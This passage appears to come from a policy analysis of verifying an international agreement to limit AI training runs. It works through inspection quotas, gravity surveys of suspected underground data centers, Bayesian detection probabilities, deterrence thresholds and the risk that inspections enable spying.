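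The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. If a survey takes five or six weeks, two or three crews could carry out that many. Twenty surveys of 4 square kilometers each would cover 80 square kilometers, or one part in 120,000 of the reference country. The quota is useless for wide-area search, and no realistic increase would change that. But it is enough to visit all 40 sites on a list of good candidates in two years.

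The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and during that time officials from another member may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. This deadline is much shorter than the nine months that passed at Kumchang-ri. Whether it is short enough depends on the training limit, as the table shows for the reference hall's 100,000 chips.

| Banned amount of training | Time the hall needs to reach it |
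| --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors who received a good cue in the first weeks of a run could survey the site and still have time to stop the run. With a limit of 10²⁴, the run would end before they could get to the site. Daley warns that finding a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." To get a warning under a low limit, inspectors must find the hall while the state is still digging it or installing the chips. Late discovery still has some value, since a secret project would probably use the hall for many experiments.

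### From missing chips to one mountain

The following example combines the steps, using illustrative probabilities and assuming that the country has at most one hidden hall of the reference size.

As in the earlier chip-count example, inspectors first put the chance that the hall exists at 20 percent, then raise it to 44 percent after finding at least 100,000 H100-equivalents missing.

Analysts next compare grid records with satellite images and list 40 places with a large, steady supply of power and signs of underground work. They think there is a 70 percent chance that the hall is on the list if it exists. It could be missing because it has its own power plant or because the records are false. After accounting for the possibility that there is no hall, the chance that it is on the list is 31 percent, or an average of about 0.8 percent per site.

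A former contractor then names one of the 40, a disused mine. Someone making up a report would also pick a plausible mine, so the analysts treat the report as only 10 times as likely if the hall is there as if it isn't, rather than 40 times as in the earlier example. The chance that the hall is in that mine rises to 7 percent, which is enough for an inspection. A crew surveys the mine with the usual 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate.

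| Stage | Hall at the named mine | Hall anywhere in the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any evidence | Negligible | 20% |
| Chip count finds 100,000 missing | Negligible | 44% |
| List of 40 sites | 0.8% | 44% |
| Contractor names the mine | 7% | 48% |
| Survey gives an alarm | 88% | 93% |
| Or survey finds nothing | 0.4% | 44% |
| All 40 sites surveyed, nothing found | 0.6% | 21% |

An alarm would justify demanding entry. The remaining 12 percent covers natural cavities, old workings and other underground plants, and someone inside could identify the site in minutes. If the host refuses, inspectors should be careful about what they conclude, because a state with a missile bunker in the same mountain might refuse just as one hiding a data center would. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the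 site contains.

The survey is more likely to find nothing. In that case the mine almost certainly has no hidden hall, but the chance that there is one somewhere in the country only falls back to 44 percent, where it was before the contractor spoke. Inspectors still have to work through the other 39 sites, which takes the rest of the two years.

Even if inspectors find nothing at any site on the list, a 21 percent chance of a hidden hall remains, about the same as at the start. Almost all of that chance comes from places that were never on the list. A perfect instrument would lower the figure only to 19 percent. If the list had a 90 percent chance of including the hall, the figure would be 11 percent with the original instrument. Inspectors in this position would gain more from better records and more informants than from better gravity meters.

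The instrument matters more if the hall is deeper than expected. If the survey detects only half of all halls, the final figure after two years of inspections is 37 percent, which leaves the question largely unresolved.

### How good a chance of detection is enough

A 21 percent chance of a secret hall sounds like failure. But if the hall had existed, the inspectors would have had about a two-thirds chance of finding it (70 percent that it is on the list, times 95 percent that the survey detects it). Whether that would deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If undetected cheating is worth G to it, and being caught costs it L, cheating is a bad bet when the chance of detection is greater than

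G/(G + L)

A 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a state if being caught would harm it three times as much as success would benefit it, but the chance must be 50 percent if the harm and benefit are equal. The penalties might be severe, which supports the view that a fair chance of detection suffices. The draft agreement provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the facility, and the state would also lose its chips. The state has to keep the secret for years, and a site with a 20 percent chance of discovery each year has a 67 percent chance of discovery within five.

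However, G may be enormous. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI could give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. If a government believed it would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose by being caught, only a detection chance above 90 percent would deter it. Scher and Thiergart assume that opponents would spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification to make cheating many times slower or more expensive.

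Baker and colleagues add that a cheating state will choose the method least likely to expose it. Even excellent monitoring of declared data centers therefore does little good if a hidden one has a two-thirds chance of escaping notice, though it does force the state to build one.

Besides deterring cheating, an agreement must convince each side that the other is complying. Otherwise, either side may start a secret project of its own as insurance. Scher and colleagues fear that suspicion alone could destroy the agreement. In the worked example, the inspectors had a good chance of catching a cheat but could not give the other side much reassurance. A fair chance of detection may therefore deter a cautious government from cheating but still leave its rival too nervous to stay in the agreement.

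### Whether inspections invite spying

A state might request inspections to look at places that have nothing to do with AI. This is a reasonable fear with underground sites, because many of them are military. A survey for a data center would also record the size of a nearby command bunker and when its generators run. Twenty visits a year to a country's most sensitive mountains could be harassment even if inspectors found nothing.

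The draft agreement limits the risk by letting the inspected state approve the inspectors, restricting their reports to what is relevant to the agreement, and capping requests with a quota. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where escorts from the host country accompanied inspectors throughout. These rules protect the host, but each also gives it a way to obstruct inspections. For example, a state could reject every inspector unless both sides approve a list in advance, as the draft recommends.

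Daley goes further, arguing that better monitoring technology can "narrow the space for agreement." Monitoring that reassures one side also reveals the other's secrets, and better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data, including data stored years earlier. In his view, a state that expects this will restrict access. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

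The mechanism is plausible, but Daley doesn't show how strong it is, and his main concern is monitoring inside known data centers. Better instruments can also reduce intrusion. If satellite images and grid records narrow 500 suspicious places to 40, inspectors need to enter far fewer sites. Daley accepts this, but considers it only one side of the tradeoff.

Daley proposes designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, in a way that the inspected state can check. In a gravity survey, the crew could feed its readings into a computer that both sides had examined. The computer would report only whether there is a void above an agreed size within an agreed depth, then erase the rest of the data. Baker and colleagues propose jointly secured computers of this kind for checking AI training. Daley considers it unproven that such filtering would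 hold up against a determined state. Filtering would be easier for a gravity map of one hillside than for an AI company's records, because the map contains much less information.

The short range of geophysical instruments is an advantage here. A gravity meter on one hillside reveals almost nothing about a bunker in the next valley, so a host country can judge fairly well what it would disclose by admitting a survey crew. An instrument that could search a whole country for data centers would also map its missile tunnels and command posts, and few governments would sign an agreement that let a rival use it.
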